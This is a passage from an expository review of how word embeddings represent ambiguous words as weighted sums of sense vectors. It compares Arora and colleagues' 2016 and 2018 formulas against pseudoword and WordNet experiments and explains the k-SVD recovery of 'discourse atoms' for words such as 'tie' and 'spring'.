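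A trace of the earlier theory remains in the published 2018 text. To work out which sense of a word a sentence uses, Arora and colleagues treat the weights in the word's vector as probabilities of use, citing Theorem 2. They add that this means ignoring "low-order terms involving the logarithm in the theorem statement", but the published Theorem 2 contains no logarithm. The remark presumably comes from an earlier draft of the theorem, though the paper doesn't explain it.

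### Are word vectors spread evenly?

Both versions of the model need word vectors that point evenly in all directions. Arora and colleagues tested this using the singular values of the table of vectors, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of 300 perpendicular directions. If the spread were perfectly even, all 300 values would be equal. For SN vectors, the smallest was 11 and the root-mean-square average was 34.3, which Arora and colleagues considered consistent with the model. The average was 1.4 times the smallest value for GloVe, 3.1 times for skip-gram, and 10.1 times for CBOW, the other variant of word2vec.

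This test shows that no direction is nearly unused, but it could miss a few that are used far more than the rest. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found such directions in every set of vectors they examined, including Arora and colleagues' own. The vectors also don't centre on zero. Arora and colleagues' 68,430 vectors have an average length of 2.27, and their mean has a length of 0.70. If their directions were random and independent, the mean would have a length of about 0.01. For skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, the mean was more than half as long as a typical vector. Even after Mu and Viswanath subtracted the mean, much of what remained of most vectors lay in about 8 of the 300 dimensions, and the strongest directions largely reflected word frequency. They concluded that this contradicts the model's assumption.

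A mean of that size also raises the cosine similarity between unrelated words. Two skip-gram vectors that share nothing except the mean would have a cosine similarity of about 0.29, compared with the 0.06 typical of random directions. For Arora and colleagues' vectors, it would be about 0.1.

Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found an even more lopsided arrangement. Negative sampling is the common way to train skip-gram. For each real neighbour of a focus word, it also draws a few random words and pushes the focus word's vector away from theirs. Mimno and Thompson trained 50-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia text and sampled 400 words across the range of frequencies. All 400 words' vectors pointed in roughly the direction of the mean vector. The second set of vectors, which represent words as neighbours, pointed the opposite way. The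 crowding grew as the number of random words per real neighbour rose from one to fifteen. GloVe vectors showed no such pattern.

They traced the effect to the start of training. All inner products are then near zero, so each random word pushes about as hard as a real neighbour pulls, and there are more random words than neighbours. The crowding may persist for a fairly harmless reason. Skip-gram's inner products approximate PMI minus a constant, which grows with the number of random words. GloVe has separate correction terms that can absorb such a constant, but skip-gram can produce it only through the vectors themselves. If all word vectors share one direction and all neighbour vectors share its opposite, every inner product falls by a similar amount.

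Each vector is the shared mean plus a remainder. The weights in the 2018 formula add up to 1, so the weighted sum contains the mean once, as the word's real vector does. For a word with one sense nine times as common as the other, the 2016 weights add up to 1.52, so the sum contains too much of the mean unless the mean is subtracted from the vectors first. An uneven spread of vectors therefore undermines the proof of Theorem 2 but leaves its formula more plausible than the 2016 one, at least for the part that all words share.

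### Is the normaliser nearly constant?

Arora and colleagues computed Z(c) for 1,000 random directions and found that most values were within 10% of the average. The values for GloVe and CBOW vectors were also clustered around their average. Mu and Viswanath measured Z(c) along the principal directions of the vectors and divided the smallest value by the largest, so a constant Z(c) would give 1. They got 0.7 for word2vec but only 0.065 for GloVe, where the largest value was about fifteen times the smallest.

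These findings are compatible. A random direction in 300 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any few given directions, so a random sample rarely includes one close to the overfull directions, which Mu and Viswanath tested directly. Scale also explains some of the difference between GloVe and word2vec. Mu and Viswanath used a c of length 1 for both, but the GloVe vectors were about four times as long, and longer vectors make the exponentials vary more.

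In the model's defence, only a few directions cause the trouble. When Mu and Viswanath subtracted the mean and removed the top two directions from the GloVe vectors, the ratio rose from 0.065 to 0.6. Removing three from word2vec brought it to 0.95. The vectors' agreement with human judgements of word similarity also improved, by 2.3% on average, which suggests that the removed directions contribute little to meaning. Both A and this procedure reduce the effect of what is common to all text, though A works on averages of neighbours and the procedure works on the word vectors themselves.

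Mu and Viswanath also revised the theory to let the vectors spread evenly around a point other than zero, provided that the point lies fairly close to zero and in a space of few dimensions. Under that weaker condition, the most likely vectors given the text are still close to those obtained by fitting PMI. Arora and colleagues had already offered a different weaker condition, in which the vectors may form clusters as long as Z(c) is nearly constant in almost all directions and the singular values resemble those of random vectors. Both revisions preserve the link between inner products and PMI, but Theorem 2 also requires the ambiguous word to behave like a word with a single vector.

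### Fixed neighbours and missing grammar

In the thought experiment, relabelling "tie" doesn't change the vector for "blouse". In real training, the vector for "blouse" would move slightly, since "tie" is one of its neighbours. This should hardly matter when only one word among tens of thousands is relabelled. It matters more when many words are relabelled together, and Arora and colleagues warn that the original vectors then approximate the sense vectors poorly.

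They also tested the sum without holding any vectors fixed. After merging words into pseudowords, they retrained all the word2vec vectors from a random start, which put them in a differently rotated space. They used the unmerged words to learn a linear map back to the old space and applied it to the pseudowords. The mapped vectors had cosines of 0.86 to 0.92 with the predicted ones, and the squared distance between them was 20% to 32% of the predicted vector's squared length. So the sum still holds approximately when the rest of the vocabulary isn't frozen.

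The model also leaves out grammar. Once the discourse is fixed, each word in a window is independent of the others, so word order has no effect. Arora and colleagues accept that such a simple model can't explain every co-occurrence. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) later extended the random walk to include syntax. The omission could matter for "tie", because the noun and the verb differ in grammar as well as in topic.

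### Explanations without a random walk

More recent theory starts from the training objective and makes fewer assumptions about how people produce text. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025), Karkada, Simon and colleagues replaced word2vec's objective with a simpler approximation that trains and performs very similarly. They could then solve for the final vectors using only the statistics of the text and the training settings. They found that training learns one group of directions at a time, each perpendicular to the earlier ones.

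*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses this result. It builds word2vec's vectors from the leading eigenvectors of a normalised co-occurrence table. These eigenvectors are the patterns that account for most of the table. A vector with more dimensions keeps more fine patterns, so a rare sense that depends on a very fine pattern could be missing from a 300-dimensional vector. The sum would still hold because, with the other vectors fixed, the sense's own vector would lack that pattern too.

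Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) criticise the random walk more directly in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. Word vectors could be perfectly even only if all the important eigenvalues of the PMI table, which measure the strength of its patterns, were identical, but in Wikipedia they vary widely. Korchinski and colleagues also think it unlikely that the geometry of the space of meanings has nothing to do with relations such as male and female.

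In their alternative model, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently multiplies the probability that two words co-occur. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so pairs of words that differ only in the same attribute differ by the same vector. On analogy questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", vectors built from the logarithm of Wikipedia's co-occurrence ratios did better than vectors built from the ratios themselves.

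In the attribute model, attributes multiply a word's co-occurrence ratios, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Senses add to the ratios instead, and the logarithm of a sum is not generally the sum of the logarithms. "Queen" is both royal and feminine in the same sentence, but "tie" means a garment in one sentence and a drawn match in another. The attribute model shows, without assuming a random walk, that word vectors can have linear structure, but it doesn't explain why an ambiguous word's vector should be a sum of its sense vectors.

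The eigenvector theory comes closer, but only for weak associations. Its normalised table approximates PMI when two words occur together about as often as chance predicts. In that range, PMI also mixes in proportion to frequency, and the 2018 weights should apply. The neighbours that best identify a rare sense fall outside this range. In the invented example, "silk" appears near the clothing sense of "tie" 67 times as often as chance predicts.

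## How well does the sum hold when it is tested?

The simplest way to test the sum is with pseudowords, such as a single token that replaces every "blouse" and every "volcano" in a text collection. Research on word-sense disambiguation had long used them. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* points out that dictionary senses may be too fine or too coarse for the data, whereas experimenters can build pseudowords from two words of the same frequency and part of speech.

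### The 2016 pseudowords

Arora and colleagues picked two words at random, merged them into one pseudoword everywhere in the text, and trained a vector for it while keeping all other vectors fixed. They repeated this for a wide range of frequency ratios between the two words. The cosine between the new vector and the plane spanned by the two original vectors averaged 0.97 (standard deviation 0.02), so about 6% of the new vector's squared length lay outside the plane. A random vector in 300 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.08 with a plane. The weakest form of the linearity assertion, that a word's vector lies near the span of its sense vectors, therefore holds very well for pseudowords.

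They also measured the weights for 100 pseudowords. The more common word's weight stayed near 1, while the rarer word's weight fell as the frequency ratio r grew. The 2016 formula, with its constant of about 0.5, came from these measurements. The correlation between the rarer word's weight and −log r was 0.67, so the ratio explains only about 45% of the variance in the weight, and the rarer word's weight could differ considerably between two pseudowords with the same ratio. The 2016 derivation allows for some of this variation, because the effect of dilution depends on how strong a word's associations were to begin with.

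The correlation is weak evidence for a specifically logarithmic formula. Suppose the rarer word's weight were exactly its share of occurrences, as in the 2018 formula, and the ratios were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100. That weight would still correlate with −log r at about 0.93, because both fall steadily as r grows.

The size of the weights is much more informative. At a ratio of ten to one, the fit gives the rarer word a weight of about 0.5, more than five times what the 2018 formula predicts. None of the other experiments estimated the weights directly. However, the 2016 formula summarises these same 100 pseudowords, so its agreement with them isn't an independent test.

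### The 2018 pseudowords

For the 2018 version, Arora and colleagues tested the frequency-weighted average in a new experiment. They merged 10, 1,000 or 30,000 random pairs of words and again kept the vectors of all unmerged words fixed. They then compared each pseudoword's trained vector with the vector their theorem predicted. They reported the cosine similarity and a relative error, which is the squared distance between the two vectors divided by the squared length of the predicted one.

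| Pairs merged | GloVe, cosine | GloVe, relative error | SN, cosine | SN, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Merging 30,000 pairs replaces about 90% of the vocabulary, so the original vectors no longer approximate the sense vectors well. The cosines still stay far above chance.

It is harder to explain why SN's vectors fit the prediction much less well at 1,000 pairs. The change to the text is small: those pairs involve only 2,000 words, about 3% of a vocabulary of 68,430, so nearly all the neighbours are ordinary words with their original vectors. GloVe's cosine didn't change. The drop for SN is awkward because Arora and colleagues used that method for their main experiments on senses.

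### What the cosines can and cannot tell apart

A cosine of 0.91 is strong evidence that a pseudoword's vector is made largely from the vectors of its two words, but it is weak evidence about the weights because the 2016 and 2018 predictions are so similar. For perpendicular sense vectors of equal length, the cosine between the two predictions is 0.93 when one word is nine times as common as the other, and it doesn't fall below about 0.93 at any ratio up to 100. If trained vectors followed the 2016 formula exactly, their average cosine with the 2018 prediction would be higher than the 0.91 that Arora and colleagues observed.

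Random pairs make the test even less sensitive. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank in the vocabulary (Zipf's law), so about half of all random pairs have a frequency ratio below 2, and only about one in nine has a ratio above 9. At a ratio of 2, the two formulas' predictions have a cosine similarity of 0.97.

A useful baseline would be to ignore the rarer word and use the more common word's vector as the prediction. If pseudowords followed the 2018 formula perfectly, this baseline would have an average cosine of about 0.88 under the same assumptions. It would score lower on real vectors because they contain noise, but without that actual score, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.91 comes from including the rarer word.

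The relative error is more useful than the cosine because it reflects length, which is where the two formulas disagree most. If the 2016 weights were exactly right, the average relative error against the 2018 prediction would be roughly 0.6 for random pairs under Zipf's law. With 10 merged pairs, Arora and colleagues found about half that, 0.29 for GloVe and 0.32 for SN. A cosine of 0.91 and an error of 0.29 would be consistent with a trained vector about 25% longer than predicted. At the median ratio of 2, the 2016 weights would make it 76% longer.

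This estimate is rough because it treats averages as typical of a pseudoword. But it suggests that the lengths in the 2018 experiment are closer to the 2018 formula, which is hard to reconcile with the weights measured in 2016. The word2vec pseudowords that Arora and colleagues retrained from scratch had relative errors of at most 0.32, which supports the same conclusion.

### Length and direction also depend on frequency

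Even a perfect formula for the weights would leave some of the remaining mismatch. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) split words instead of merging them. In 482 million words of Wikipedia, they replaced each occurrence of a word such as "squad" with one of several numbered versions, chosen at random, and then trained 100-dimensional CBOW vectors on the result. The first version took about half of the occurrences, the second a quarter, and so on. Because the replacement was random, the versions had essentially the same contexts and differed only in frequency.

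If a sense is defined as a distribution of neighbouring words, these versions all have the same sense, but their vectors differed. More frequent versions had longer vectors, and the direction shifted gradually with frequency. A pseudoword is more frequent than either of the words merged into it, so its vector should be somewhat longer than a weighted average would predict and point in a slightly different direction. The score of 0.91 may therefore be closer to the best achievable than it looks.

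In a second experiment, which bears on the weights, Wilson and Schakel kept a word's frequency constant but moved a growing share of its occurrences to random places in the text. The random occurrences act like an extra sense with no meaning. As their share grew from zero to one, the word's vector changed smoothly from the original vector to a short one perpendicular to it, and its length fell roughly linearly.

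The frequency-weighted average predicts a linear fall: when half the occurrences are random, the real sense should keep half its weight. By the reasoning behind the 2016 formula, it should lose only about 15%. The result therefore supports the 2018 weights, at least for CBOW. It may not apply to other methods, because CBOW averages the vectors of the surrounding words during training, while skip-gram handles each neighbour separately.

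The 2018 weights also have theoretical support that doesn't depend on the random walk. In *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021) treat ambiguity as a logical "or". Each occurrence of "case" means either "box" or "instance", so the probability of "case" in any context is the sum of the probabilities of "box" and "instance". From this they derive the same frequency-weighted average, provided that all PMI values are close to zero. Real text doesn't meet this condition, but they report that the formula still held well in their experiment.

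### Why pseudowords are an easy case

The 2016 derivation assumes separate neighbours. Two words picked at random are usually unrelated, so they fit this assumption much better than the senses of "paint" do.

Related senses also make a high cosine easier to achieve. Suppose two equally common senses have vectors with a cosine of 0.5. Either vector alone then has a cosine of 0.87 with their sum, compared with 0.71 for perpendicular senses, so even a prediction that left out half of the word's uses would appear to do well. A high cosine is therefore weaker evidence for the theory when it is tested on real words, for which the theory also has less justification.

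Pseudowords are also simpler than real ambiguous words. Each has exactly two senses, and every occurrence belongs to one or the other. Both original words were also frequent enough to be included in the vocabulary, which in Arora and colleagues' Wikipedia collection meant at least 1,000 occurrences. A rare sense of a real word may occur far less often than that, and then even a vector trained on that sense alone would be unreliable. The pseudoword experiments show that merging two well-defined words produces roughly a weighted sum, but they don't establish how well the sum describes real ambiguous words such as "tie" or "paint".

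### Predicting a vector from its contexts

Arora and colleagues also tested their first theorem, that a single matrix turns the average vector of a word's contexts into the word's own vector. They sampled paragraphs from Wikipedia and averaged the vectors of the text around each word. They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best turned these averages into the words' GloVe vectors, holding back a random third of the words.

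For the held-back words, the predicted vector had an average cosine of 0.94 to 0.96 with the real one, rising with the number of paragraphs sampled. Without the matrix, the averages had a cosine of only about 0.58 with the real vectors. The regression was fitted without the test words, so memorisation can't explain the result, and a single linear map does connect contexts to vectors across the vocabulary.

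This supports the 2018 weights. The reasoning behind the second theorem implies that if the map accurately predicts the vector for "tie", and would do the same for the vectors of its separate senses, then the vector for "tie" must be close to the frequency-weighted sum of the sense vectors.

The reported averages don't show whether the prediction works as well for ambiguous words as for others. Suppose "tie" had two perpendicular senses, one nine times as common as the other, and its vector followed the 2016 formula. Even if a map predicted both sense vectors perfectly, its prediction for "tie" would have a cosine of only 0.93 with the word's actual vector. A drop that small in a minority of words would hardly change an average of 0.95. Comparing ambiguous words with unambiguous ones of similar frequency would be a much better test.

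### Senses taken from a dictionary

Arora and colleagues used WordNet to test real ambiguous words without labelling a whole text collection by hand. WordNet gives a definition and often example sentences for each sense of a word. For each sense, they combined the vectors of the words in this text into one vector and applied the matrix from the previous experiment. If the linearity assertion is correct, a word's real vector should lie near the span of the resulting sense vectors.

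The average cosine between a word's vector and the span was between 0.72 and 0.76 for GloVe, skip-gram and SN vectors. A little over half of a typical vector's squared length therefore lay within the span, compared with 94% for the 2016 pseudowords. Some loss is inevitable because a sentence or two gives only a crude estimate of a sense's typical neighbours.

Arora and colleagues compared this with the cosine of about 0.1 expected for random vectors. But that baseline is too low for real word vectors, which share common directions. Any span containing the direction of the mean skip-gram vector could have a cosine of 0.5 or more with a typical word, whatever the senses were.

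Arora and colleagues did not report a baseline using the definitions of other words, which would be the fair comparison. One could measure the cosine between the vector for "tie" and the span obtained from the definitions of "spring", provided both words have the same number of senses. If that cosine were 0.3, then 0.75 would be good evidence, but if it were 0.65, most of the result would reflect what all English text has in common.

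WordNet's example sentences usually contain the word they illustrate. Unless one removes that word first, its own vector goes into the sense vectors that are supposed to predict it, which would raise the cosine even if the linearity assertion were false. The experiment also measures only the distance to the span, so it does not test the weights.

### Real senses in Wikipedia

The best evidence about real ambiguous words comes from WIKI-PSE, a data set Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues built from Wikipedia's links. It has 44,250 words for training the classifiers and the same number for testing. Half of the words have only one class, and the average is 1.75 classes per word.

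The classifiers recognised a word's classes best from an equal-weight sum of its class vectors, next best from its trained vector, and least well from a frequency-weighted sum. All three scored above 0.75, whereas guessing according to how common each class is would score 0.273. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues concluded that training weights the senses somewhere between equally and by frequency.

Both sums have an advantage over the trained vector, because the link labels separated the classes before training. The frequency-weighted sum still came last, which makes it more likely that frequency weighting suppresses rare classes more than ordinary training does.

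It is therefore reasonable to infer that the weights fall more slowly than frequency, but the scores don't identify the formula. The 2016 weights and weights proportional to the square root of frequency both lie between equal and proportional weights. If one sense is three times as common as another, the rarer sense gets 0.76 of the more common sense's weight under the 2016 formula, 0.58 under the square-root rule and 0.33 under the 2018 formula. All three would be consistent with a weight below 1, and the first two would fit the observed order.

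Vector length also complicates the comparison. Zhou and Bollegala found that rarer senses tend to have shorter vectors, so a frequency-weighted sum may discount a rare sense twice, through both its small weight and its short vector. This would still be a flaw in the 2018 formula, which applies its weights to the sense vectors whatever their length. But the gap in scores can't be attributed to the weights alone. The trained vector might also retain information about a rare class in a form that no weighted sum would reproduce.

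Another experiment by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues gave a less clear result. They trained classifiers to tell from a word's vector whether the word had one class or several. Accuracy was 81.2% with trained vectors, 81.1% with frequency-weighted sums and 97.1% with equal-weight sums. A classifier that used only the word's frequency scored 64.8%. By this measure, trained vectors look very much like frequency-weighted sums.

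### What happens to rare senses

The classifiers were much more likely to miss a class that accounted for a small share of a word's uses. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured recall, the proportion of a word's true classes that the classifiers recognised. They used 400-dimensional vectors from structured skip-gram, a variant of skip-gram that takes word order into account. Recall dropped sharply for classes with less than a 30% share when the classifiers used trained vectors, and for those with less than a 40% share when they used the frequency-weighted sum. With the equal-weight sum, recall fell less abruptly and was still about 90% for classes with a 30% share.

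These thresholds allow a crude estimate of the weights. In a frequency-weighted sum for a word with two classes, a class with 40% of the uses has about 0.67 times the other's weight. If recall begins to drop at the same relative weight in trained vectors, where the threshold is 30%, then training gives a class with 30% of the uses about 0.67 times the other's weight. The 2018 formula predicts 0.43 and the 2016 formula predicts 0.82, so the estimate lies between them. It is weak evidence on its own because it depends on two thresholds read from a graph and ignores words with more than two classes.

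The thresholds also show that a sense doesn't have to be very rare to be missed. If one sense of a two-sense word has a 30% share, the other is only 2.3 times as common. The problem is worse for words with many senses, since few of those senses can have a large share. For words with more than three classes, recall from trained vectors was between 0.6 and 0.7, about 0.1 higher than from the frequency-weighted sum but lower than from the equal-weight sum.

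A class's small share of a word's uses isn't the only cause of lost recall. Such a class often has few uses in total, and many words in WIKI-PSE occur only a few hundred times or less. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues grouped classes by total number of occurrences, all three kinds of vector did well on classes with more than 20. The equal-weight sum gives every class the same weight, so its loss of recall must come from something else, such as poorly trained class vectors.

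One comparison gives no sign that more training text solves the problem with rare senses, as it should if a lack of examples were the only cause. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tried publicly available GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion tokens, over ten times as much text as they used for their own. On a harder subset of words, the GloVe vectors scored 0.685, compared with 0.715 for their own trained vectors and 0.767 for the equal-weight sum. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the training methods and texts differ.

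An earlier experiment avoided the problem of scarce data by using an artificial language. In *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations*, Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze (2016) generated 100,000 sentences from a simple grammar with two kinds of context, which stood for two meanings. Most words occurred in only one kind, but five occurred in both. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the unambiguous words and tested whether it could detect the rarer meaning of the ambiguous ones as the frequency ratio of the two meanings rose from 1:1 to 3:1.

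When the meanings were equally frequent, all six methods were close to 100% accurate. Vectors of PMI values that weren't compressed into fewer dimensions failed on every ambiguous word once the more common meaning was about 1.8 times as frequent as the other. Skip-gram was still close to 100% accurate when one meaning was three times as frequent as the other. CBOW was the least robust of the five learned methods, which fits Wilson and Schakel's finding that CBOW vectors shrink in proportion to the share of random contexts.

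So a single skip-gram vector can preserve a sense that accounts for a quarter of a word's uses, at least in a language this simple. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze still named skewed sense frequencies as the main challenge for single vectors. They also warned against judging a vector by its nearest neighbours. A rare sense has little effect on overall similarity, so it may not show up among the closest words even when a classifier can detect it.

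A small weight for rare senses is an advantage for many practical purposes. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used their vectors to classify names and other nouns in sentences, the order of the three kinds reversed. The frequency-weighted sum scored 65.4, the trained vector 64.6 and the equal-weight sum 61.6. For example, "Friday" usually means a day but is also part of the name Friday Mountain. With equal weights, the classifier labelled "Friday" as a location in a sentence about an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office. With frequency weights, the mountain sense contributed almost nothing to the vector, and the classifier correctly chose "time".

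## How are the senses recovered from the word vectors?

Infinitely many combinations of vectors add up to the vector for "tie", so Arora and colleagues expressed every word's vector as a combination of directions from one limited set. The direction for the clothing sense of "tie" is then also part of the vectors for "blouse" and "trousers".

### Sharing directions across words

An invented example in three dimensions shows how senses shared between words narrow the possible sense directions. The axes stand for clothing, sport and music. "Tie" and "cap" (a hat, or an appearance for a national team) mix clothing and sport in different proportions, so their vectors span a plane. "Bow" and other words that mix clothing and music span a second plane. Within either plane alone, any two directions that aren't on the same line could be the senses. But the two planes meet only along the clothing axis.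 If the words in each plane share two sense directions, and one of those directions is common to both planes, it must lie on that axis.

Chance overlaps are even rarer in 300 dimensions. A vector built from five directions lies in a five-dimensional subspace, and two such subspaces chosen at random share no direction. A direction that helps build the vectors of a hundred different words is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence.

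Arora and colleagues turned this idea into an optimisation problem. The program looks for m directions of length 1, A₁ to Aₘ, and for coefficients α(w, j) that make

Σ_w ‖ v(w) − Σ_j α(w, j) · A_j ‖²

as small as possible, on the condition that no word has more than k coefficients other than zero. Inside the bars is the part of a word's vector that its chosen directions fail to reproduce. The outer sum adds up the squared lengths of these errors over the whole vocabulary. The coding is called sparse because almost all the coefficients are zero.

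Arora and colleagues call the directions discourse atoms. In their random-walk model, a discourse about clothing is likely to produce "shoe", "jacket" and the garment sense of "tie". Its direction should therefore have a large inner product with the vectors for all three, so it can be used in place of the unknown vector for the garment sense.

Sharing atoms across the vocabulary greatly restricts the possible answers. About 60,000 word vectors with 300 entries each contain 18 million numbers. With 2,000 atoms and five coefficients per word, the program has to reproduce them from 600,000 numbers for the atoms and 300,000 coefficients, plus a record of which atoms each word uses. For "tie" alone there were more unknown numbers than known ones, but for the whole vocabulary there are only a twentieth as many unknowns as knowns. Each atom has to serve about 150 words on average, so an atom that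 suits only "tie" takes a place that could go to one many words use.

### How k-SVD finds the atoms

The condition on k makes the problem hard, because the program has to find the atoms and decide which words use them at the same time. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, published the algorithm that Arora and colleagues used. They designed it for signals such as images and tried it on small patches of face photographs. For word vectors it works like this:

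1. Take m word vectors at random, scale them to length 1 and use them as provisional atoms.
2. Keep the atoms fixed and choose up to k of them for each word. Finding the best k is NP-hard, so the usual shortcut is greedy. The program picks the atom with the largest inner product with the word's vector, ignoring its sign, and subtracts as much of it as possible. It then picks the atom that best matches the remainder, and so on, readjusting the coefficients as it goes.
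3. Keep the choices fixed and improve the atoms one at a time. For each atom, take only the words that use it, and subtract the contributions of their other atoms. Then find the one direction that best fits all the remainders, with a new coefficient for each word.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

The second half of the name comes from step 3, which uses the singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the best approximation to the table of remainders by multiples of a single direction (a rank-one fit). The fit has to leave out the words that don't use the atom. Otherwise, nearly every word would receive a little of every atom, and the limit of k would no longer hold.

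This example uses three words and two atoms in the invented space with axes for clothing, sport and music. The word vectors are (5, 0, 0) for "blouse", (4, 3, 0) for "tie" and (4, 0, 3) for "bow". The sport atom is already correct at (0, 1, 0). The clothing atom started as the vector for "bow" scaled to length 1, so it is (0.8, 0, 0.6), which is 37 degrees from the clothing axis towards the music axis.

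In step 2, "tie" has an inner product of 3.2 with the clothing atom and 3 with the sport atom, so the program picks clothing first and sport second. Their weighted sum is (2.56, 3, 1.92), which leaves a squared error of 5.76. "Blouse" uses only the clothing atom, with a coefficient of 4 and a squared error of 9. "Bow" fits perfectly because the clothing atom points in the same direction. The total squared error is 14.76.

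In step 3, the program subtracts the sport atom's contribution from "tie", which leaves (4, 0, 0). The remainders for "blouse" and "bow" are their whole vectors, (5, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 3). The single direction that best fits all three is about (0.97, 0, 0.23). The lean towards music falls from 37 degrees to 13, and the total error falls to 6.17. Ten more words like "blouse" would reduce the lean to about 2 degrees, since all the words have a clothing component and only "bow" has this particular mixture of clothing and music.

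Step 3 never increases the error, but the greedy choices in step 2 can, so Aharon and colleagues couldn't guarantee that the algorithm converges. It did converge in all their experiments. Even then, it may stop at a solution that no small change improves but that isn't the best overall. They recommend replacing any atom that few examples use, and one of any two atoms that have become nearly identical, with the example that the current atoms fit worst.

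They also tested whether k-SVD can recover known atoms. They generated 50 random directions in 20 dimensions, made 1,500 vectors that each combined three of those directions, and added noise. K-SVD found more of the original directions than two earlier algorithms did. There is no known list of original directions for word vectors, so the evidence there has to be less direct. Whether the atoms exist independently of the algorithm is a separate question.

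### Five atoms per word

Arora and colleagues applied k-SVD to their 300-dimensional SN vectors from Wikipedia. They got the best results with k = 5, which allows each word at most five atoms. They also tried giving frequent words more atoms, because these tend to have more senses, but this did not improve the results.

The error can't be used to choose k, because adding another atom nearly always reduces it, whether or not the word has another sense. Suppose the first five atoms capture everything meaningful and leave only noise. Among 2,000 random directions in 300 dimensions, the closest to that remainder typically has a cosine of about 0.2 with it. A sixth atom would therefore still remove about 4% of the remainder's squared length, but it would add a topic that has nothing to do with the word. If k is too small, the program has to drop real senses. A fixed k of five will be too large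 for many words and too small for some.

Sparse coding of word vectors predates Arora and colleagues' work. In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues published sparse word vectors without negative entries, called NNSE. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues started from existing vectors, as Arora and colleagues did. They turned 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into vectors with 3,000 entries, 91% of them zero. Instead of setting a fixed limit on the number of atoms per word, they added a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes small coefficients to zero.

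Faruqui and colleagues used a word-intrusion test to see whether people could make sense of the new dimensions. Judges saw four words that scored high on one dimension and a fifth that didn't belong, as in "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity". They picked out the intruder 71% of the time for the sparse vectors and 57% for the original ones, where guessing would give 20%. The sparse vectors also scored 4.2 points higher on average on benchmark tasks.

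However, a typical word still had about 270 nonzero entries (9% of 3,000), too many to read as a list of senses. Faruqui and colleagues wanted vectors that would work better as input to other programs, and Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had yet connected sparse coding with ambiguous words. They added a much stricter limit on the number of nonzero entries and interpreted a word's few atoms as its senses.

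### Why about 2,000 atoms?

Arora and colleagues chose m by running k-SVD several times from different random starting points and comparing the results. A large share of the atoms from one run had a close match in another. When they pooled the runs and merged the duplicates, the combined set was about as large as the set from a single run.

If 2,000 atoms had been far too few, the pool would have grown with each run. Suppose the vectors contained 5,000 equally prominent topics and each run found 2,000 of them at random. Two runs would share only about 800, so the pool would hold about 3,200 after two runs and more after a third. This argument is weaker if some topics are much easier to find than others, because every run could find the same easy ones and miss the rest.

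The appendix to the 2016 version compares five runs of 2,000 atoms. About two-thirds of the atoms in one run had a match in the others with an inner product above 0.85. At that level, the ten words nearest to one atom tend to be the ten nearest to the other, and people see the two topics as the same. Below about 0.5, the topics look quite different. Random directions in 300 dimensions would practically never reach 0.85, so this overlap is strong evidence that the atoms reflect something stable in the vectors.

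The rule for discarding unstable atoms was much weaker. It removed an atom if no atom in the other runs had an inner product above 0.2 with it. The other four runs contain 8,000 atoms, so even a random direction would pass this test about 85% of the time. Merging left 2,376 atoms, fewer than one would expect if the program had kept most of the unmatched third of every run, so the procedure was probably stricter in practice than described.

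Some of the remaining atoms were meaningless. In the main text, Arora and colleagues report around 100 of these, which either appear in the sums for a very large number of words or have no words close to them. The 2016 appendix describes a larger removal, from 2,376 atoms to 2,095. The removed atoms included the 25 most widely used, which Arora and colleagues attribute to systematic bias in the vectors or the text. Mu and Viswanath's finding that all word vectors share a few strong directions probably explains these 25, because an atom along such a direction would improve the fit for thousands of unrelated words.

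Other discarded atoms reflected oddities of Wikipedia, such as a group of its editors' user names and a group of surnames of people called Albert. Arora and colleagues found these atoms automatically by checking whether the words near an atom were also close to one another.

### The atoms for "tie" and "spring"

Each atom is only a list of 300 numbers, so people interpret it through the words whose vectors have the highest cosine with it. These are some of the nearest words for the five atoms that k-SVD assigned to "tie" and the five it assigned to "spring":

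| | "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt | beginning, until, months, earlier |
| 2 | season, teams, winning, league | dampers, brakes, suspension, absorbers |
| 3 | scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching | flower, flowers, flowering, fragrant |
| 4 | wires, cables, wiring, electrical | creek, brook, river, fork |
| 5 | operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto | humid, winters, summers, warm |

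Arora and colleagues warn that the last atom or two are often mistakes. For "tie", the atom about opera singers is clearly unrelated, and the one about electrical wiring is doubtful. The fifth atom for "spring", which is about climate, is less obviously wrong because it at least concerns seasons.

A single sense can have several atoms or none. "Tie" has two sports atoms, one for leagues and one for match reports, although a drawn match is a single sense. "Spring" has separate atoms for dates, flowers and climate, which all relate to the season. The physical act of tying has no atom, even though it is one of the three senses in Arora and colleagues' standard example. The jumping sense of "spring" is missing too. Both missing senses are verbs, and Arora and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the method seemed to do better with nouns than with other parts of speech. Part of the reason may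 be that "tying" and "tied" are spelled differently and so have their own vectors, which capture much of the evidence for the verb.

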